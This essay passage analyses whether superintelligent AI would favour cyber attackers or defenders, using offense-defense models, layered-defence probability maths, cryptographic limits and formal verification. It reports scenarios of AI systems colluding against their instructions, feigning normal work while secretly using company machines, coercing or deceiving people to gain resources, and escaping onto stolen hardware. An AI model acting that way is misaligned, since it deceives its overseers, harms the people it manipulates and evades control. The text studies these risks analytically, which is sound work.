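Fuzzers found bugs but left most of the work of writing exploits to people, whereas AI models now do both, so this history is less reassuring than it seems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, as the early internet did when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. They think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are in real danger.

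They also acknowledge that their best-known argument gives little reassurance about attackers. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise work around them. An attacker can skip those steps, but a hospital that wants to defend itself with AI can't, so slow adoption may well widen the gap between attackers and defenders.

#### What defenders have

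Defenders own the hardware and often have the source code. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that they also design the environment in which the attack takes place, deciding which machines connect to each other, how much data can leave, and which software to use. He collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. Some are nearly opposites, such as the argument that attackers must get past every defence and the argument that they need to succeed only once. He concludes that no single answer applies to the whole field.

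Slayton had similarly argued in 2017 that asking who has the advantage makes sense only for a specific operation, with a specific goal, between specific opponents. On this view, a superintelligent attacker could be nearly unstoppable against household routers and still fail against a well-run bank.

In *Offense at Scale*, the security company Irregular argues that attackers gain more than defenders from the same AI, because an attacker can apply it to the weakest point while a defender must protect every point. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, fear that AI could tip the balance completely towards attackers. But they also imagine companies using AI to continuously find and repair flaws in the software they use, without waiting for its maker. These repairs might break the software, though, and it is unclear who would then be liable.

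All of this assumes that defenders have AI about as good as the attacker's. Kapoor and Narayanan think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so any head start for defenders would be short. Karnofsky raises the possibility that the AI systems people use for defence might side with the attacking ones, in which case adding more defensive AI would not help. No recorded attack has involved anything close to that, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate with one another against their instructions.

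### When both sides improve

If attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, it isn't obvious who benefits. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, compare the problem to building a wall along a border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because the enemy can walk round it. So when both sides invest more, the attacker gains at first, and the defender gains later, once it has closed the gaps.

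Their model of software flaws works in the same way. Let *N* be the number of flaws in a system, *A* the number the attacker can find and *D* the number the defender can find, with neither larger than *N*. Each side finds a random selection. The share of flaws that the defender misses is (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the number that only the attacker knows is on average

*S* = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker and a defender each find 10 at random, the attacker will have, on average, nine that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 if each finds 50, and falls to zero if each finds all 100.

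In the model, the defender repairs every flaw it finds, which is far from true at present. If the defender repairs only a share *f* of them in time, then *S* = *A* × (*N* − *fD*) / *N*. The table compares full repair (*f* = 1) with the repair rate for Anthropic's reports, one in eight (*f* = 1/8).

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Left for the attacker if all are repaired | Left if one in eight is repaired |
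|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 24 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 75 | 19 | 68 |
| 100 | 0 | 88 |

If repairs are slow, the phase that favours the defender never begins. When both sides find the same number of vulnerabilities, the attacker's total starts to fall only if the defender repairs more than half of what it finds. The share repaired so far is one in eight, but that count includes many recent reports, so the eventual share should be higher. Still, on this model defenders would now gain more from faster repairs than from better searching.

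A superintelligent attacker might find every flaw, including any that defenders had not repaired. If defenders had repaired 99 out of 100, the attacker would still have one. How much one remaining flaw matters depends on the flaw, because breaking into a modern system often requires combining three or four.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that programmers add no new flaws during the contest and that the attacker and defender search for flaws independently. In practice, new code helps the attacker, while using similar tools helps the defender because both sides then tend to find the same flaws.

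Different organisations may also be at different points on the curve. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the model to organisations that lag behind in security. A large software company could reach the phase where more AI helps defenders while a town council with ten-year-old servers is still in the phase where more AI helps attackers.

### Many attempts or better ones

Defenders rarely rely on a single barrier. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks how many layers of defence it takes to stop AI attackers that try something different every time. Let *p* be the chance that one layer fails to stop an attempt, *n* the number of layers and *M* the number of attempts. If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets through all of them with probability *p*ⁿ, and the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

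*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)^*M*

If ten weak layers of defence each fail 43 per cent of the time, an attacker who makes five attempts has only a one-in-1,000 chance of getting through. If the attacker makes a million times as many attempts, 27 such layers keep the risk below that level. Lohn concludes that a few more defences can offset an exponential increase in attacks.

This helps defenders against an attacker whose only advantage is having many copies, but a more intelligent attacker would also raise *p*, the chance that each layer fails. An attempt must get through every layer, so the gains from a higher *p* multiply. If each layer failed 90 per cent of the time, a single attempt would have a 35 per cent chance of getting through all ten layers, and five attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

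Learning helps the attacker even more. Suppose there are 15 layers of defence, each of which stops 95 per cent of attempts. An attacker that starts afresh every time needs about 3 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If it remembers how it beat each layer, and the layer stays broken, it needs about 285. This comes from *n*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *n* is the number of layers and *p* is the chance of getting past each one.

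Its main problem is then getting caught during those 285 attempts. Lohn gives an example in which defenders have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each attempt, and when they notice one, they remove the attacker and repair everything it broke. Even 100,000 such attackers would together have less than a 5 per cent chance of a single success. Doubling the number of attackers would roughly double that chance. But if the attackers were stealthy enough that defenders noticed only 2.5 per cent of attempts, about 73 of the 100,000 would succeed.

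In this model, an attacker gains much more from stealth and skill than from numbers, and a defender gains just as much from better detection. The figures depend on the layers being independent, but real layers often are not. For example, an intruder with a senior administrator's password may get past most of them at once.

### Substitutes or complements

Much of the dispute comes down to how far intelligence can replace an attacker's other inputs. Economists have a formula for this kind of question, the constant-elasticity production function. If *I* is intelligence and *R* stands for all other resources, such as access, servers and money, then

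output = (*a I*^ρ + (1 − *a*) *R*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight of intelligence is *a*, between 0 and 1, and ρ, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. The two inputs are good substitutes when ρ is positive, like gas and electricity for heating, and complements when it is well below zero, like a driver and a lorry.

The table is only an illustration. It uses *a* = 0.5 and *R* = 1, so that output is 1 when *I* is 1.

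| ρ | Output if *I* = 100 | Output if *I* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 30.25 | 2,550 |
| Close to 0 | 10 | 100 |
| −1 (complements) | 1.98 | 2.00 |

With ρ = −1, output stays below 2 however intelligent the attacker becomes, because its other inputs are limited. With ρ = 0.5, output has no upper limit. Two people who agree about how intelligent AI will become can therefore still disagree by a factor of a thousand about what it could do, if they assume different values of ρ.

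Nobody has measured ρ for hacking, and "100 times as intelligent" has no agreed meaning. ρ must differ between tasks. An attacker who writes an exploit instead of paying millions for one clearly substitutes intelligence for money. In the tests with the attack software Incalmo, by contrast, intelligence and tools were complements, since neither got far without the other. Exploits and knowledge of the local equipment are also complements for an attacker who wants to black out a city.

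### Turning intelligence into resources

The best objection to the pessimistic row of the table is that an intelligent attacker can increase *R* by earning money, stealing servers and persuading people to help. When inputs are complements, an attacker with plenty of intelligence gains the most from increasing its other inputs. For example, with ρ = −1 and *I* = 100, raising *R* from 1 to 10 raises output from 1.98 to 18, and raising it to 100 raises output to 100.

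The speed of that growth then matters more than ρ. After six months, output would reach 78 if the attacker doubled its resources every month, but only 2.8 if it doubled them every year. Someone can accept that intelligence needs other inputs and still expect an almost unlimited attacker, if it can acquire those inputs quickly.

Karnofsky writes that AI systems could recruit people with money, promises, threats or lies, and those people could rent servers and buy property in their own names. He adds that AI systems already running on a company's computers could pretend to do their normal work while using the machines for their own purposes. A fairly small site, safe from shutdown, could then house a very large number of copies of the AI.

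Human attackers have already increased some of these inputs quickly. Kimwolf grew from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days, and North Korea stole about $1.5 billion at once from the exchange Bybit. If North Korea could spend all of that money, it could buy about 37,000 to 60,000 of the chips that ran the Toronto team's worm, at $25,000 to $40,000 each.

An attacker would probably find it harder to spend stolen money than to steal it. After weeks of laundering, somebody would have to order tens of thousands of chips and find a building with enough electricity, all without attracting attention. Renting computing power in many small amounts would attract less attention, but providers could notice and close any of the accounts. The television boxes in the Kimwolf botnet are too weak to be much of a substitute.

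Running the hundreds of millions of copies Karnofsky describes would also take all the computing power that trained the original. An AI that escaped onto stolen machines would start with a tiny part of that. His argument is therefore much more convincing for an AI that stays inside its developer's data centres and runs at its owner's expense. Such an attacker would resemble a corrupt employee who runs the whole company more than it would resemble malware. Seizing its command servers would mean seizing the developer's own computers.

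### Mathematical limits

Some barriers do not get weaker as the attacker gets more intelligent. Lohn calls these hard limits, and passwords and encryption keys are the simplest examples. A random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ of them per second would take about 10¹³ years to try them all, and half that on average to find the right one. A billion such computers would still take about 11,000 years to try them all.

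The limit depends on the key being long and random. A password of 12 random lower-case letters has about 10¹⁷ possible values, so the same computer could try them all in a tenth of a second if it could test them on its own hardware. A website that locks the account after a few wrong guesses prevents this kind of search.

Attackers usually steal encryption keys rather than guess them, because stealing is easier. They copy keys from infected computers or from code in which programmers have left them, and a 128-bit key is as easy to copy as a short one. They can also read a message before its sender encrypts it.

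A mathematical shortcut for breaking encryption would be more dramatic. Lohn points out that nobody has proved most of today's encryption secure. Experts believe it is hard to break because they have tried and failed, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might succeed. Some methods are provably secure, such as the one-time pad, which combines a message with a secret random key that is as long as the message and never reused. No attacker, however intelligent, can recover the message from the encrypted text alone, but the two sides must first exchange a key that long safely, which is impractical for most purposes.

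#### Software with a proof

Researchers can also prove mathematically how a program will behave. The standard example is seL4, a small *kernel* (the central part of an operating system, which controls what other programs may do). In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. The kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code, while a full commercial operating system has tens of millions.

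Lohn argues that even a superintelligent AI could not break formally verified software directly. It would have to attack the assumptions behind the proof, so defenders could concentrate on protecting those. The proof for seL4 assumes, among other things, that the hardware works as described and that the system starts up correctly. Real hardware sometimes fails to work as described. On some memory chips, for example, a program can change data it has no right to touch by reading neighbouring rows very rapidly.

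A proof also covers only what the specification mentions. Developers may have specified the wrong thing, or left out timing differences that can leak secrets. A secure kernel does not make the programs running on it secure either, so a banking app, for example, will still transfer money to a thief if the user instructs it to.

Superhuman intelligence could help defenders a great deal by making it easier to prove software correct. Such proofs have been rare because they take experts years of work. If AI greatly reduced that work, software makers could prove much larger programs correct and permanently rid them of some kinds of flaw. Companies would still have to spend money and time replacing their old software.

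Lohn briefly considers an AI that breaks the limits themselves, for example by predicting chaotic systems or solving problems that mathematicians have proved no computer can solve. He thinks an AI is much more likely to find an unexpected way to make one of the assumptions false.

### Missing facts and physical time

An attacker also cannot work out a fact that leaves no trace in anything it can observe. If a bank sends a customer a random six-digit code, an attacker who cannot see it has a one-in-a-million chance of getting it right with one guess, however intelligent the attacker is. A more intelligent attacker may be far better at persuading the customer to read the code out, but that requires contact with the customer.

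Some of the information an attacker needs may be known to people but never written down, such as the centrifuge settings that Stuxnet's makers needed spies to learn. A more intelligent attacker could design an attack that works under several possible settings, but it could not work out a setting that has no effect on any data it can reach.

A *disconnected network* has no link to the internet, which prevents an outside attacker from learning most facts about it. People still bring in updates, spare parts and USB sticks, so the barrier is never perfect, but malware that gets in this way usually cannot send information out or receive instructions. It has to work on equipment its maker has never seen, possibly on the first attempt. Superhuman planning would help, and the malware could carry a small AI model to adapt on the spot, if the machines inside could run it.

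Other limits concern time. Lohn notes that an attacker cannot copy data out faster than the connection allows. Sending 100 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine days. An intelligent attacker can avoid most of this delay by reading the files where they are and copying only the thousandth that matters, which takes 13 minutes.

Much of an attack already runs as fast as it can. In his 2026 paper, Lohn observes that programs scan networks automatically, that encrypting a disk takes the same time whether a person or an AI starts it, and that an attacker who sends a phishing email has to wait until somebody reads it. Defenders can add further delays by limiting transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

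His model also shows why an attacker's speed relative to the defenders matters more than its absolute speed. Let λ be the rate at which defenders detect an intruder and τ the time it takes to get past one layer. The chance of getting past *n* layers unnoticed is e^(−λτ*n*). If both sides become ten times faster, λ rises tenfold, τ falls to a tenth, and the chance of success per attack stays the same, although the attacker can make more attacks. If only the attacker becomes faster, the chance rises. With ten layers and λτ initially equal to 1, doubling the attacker's speed raises it from about 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 150.

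Superhuman intelligence would help an attacker less with physical processes, because thinking faster does not make a factory deliver chips sooner. But an attacker that has stayed hidden can wait, as Volt Typhoon has done for years, so these delays protect a victim only if somebody uses the time to look for intruders.
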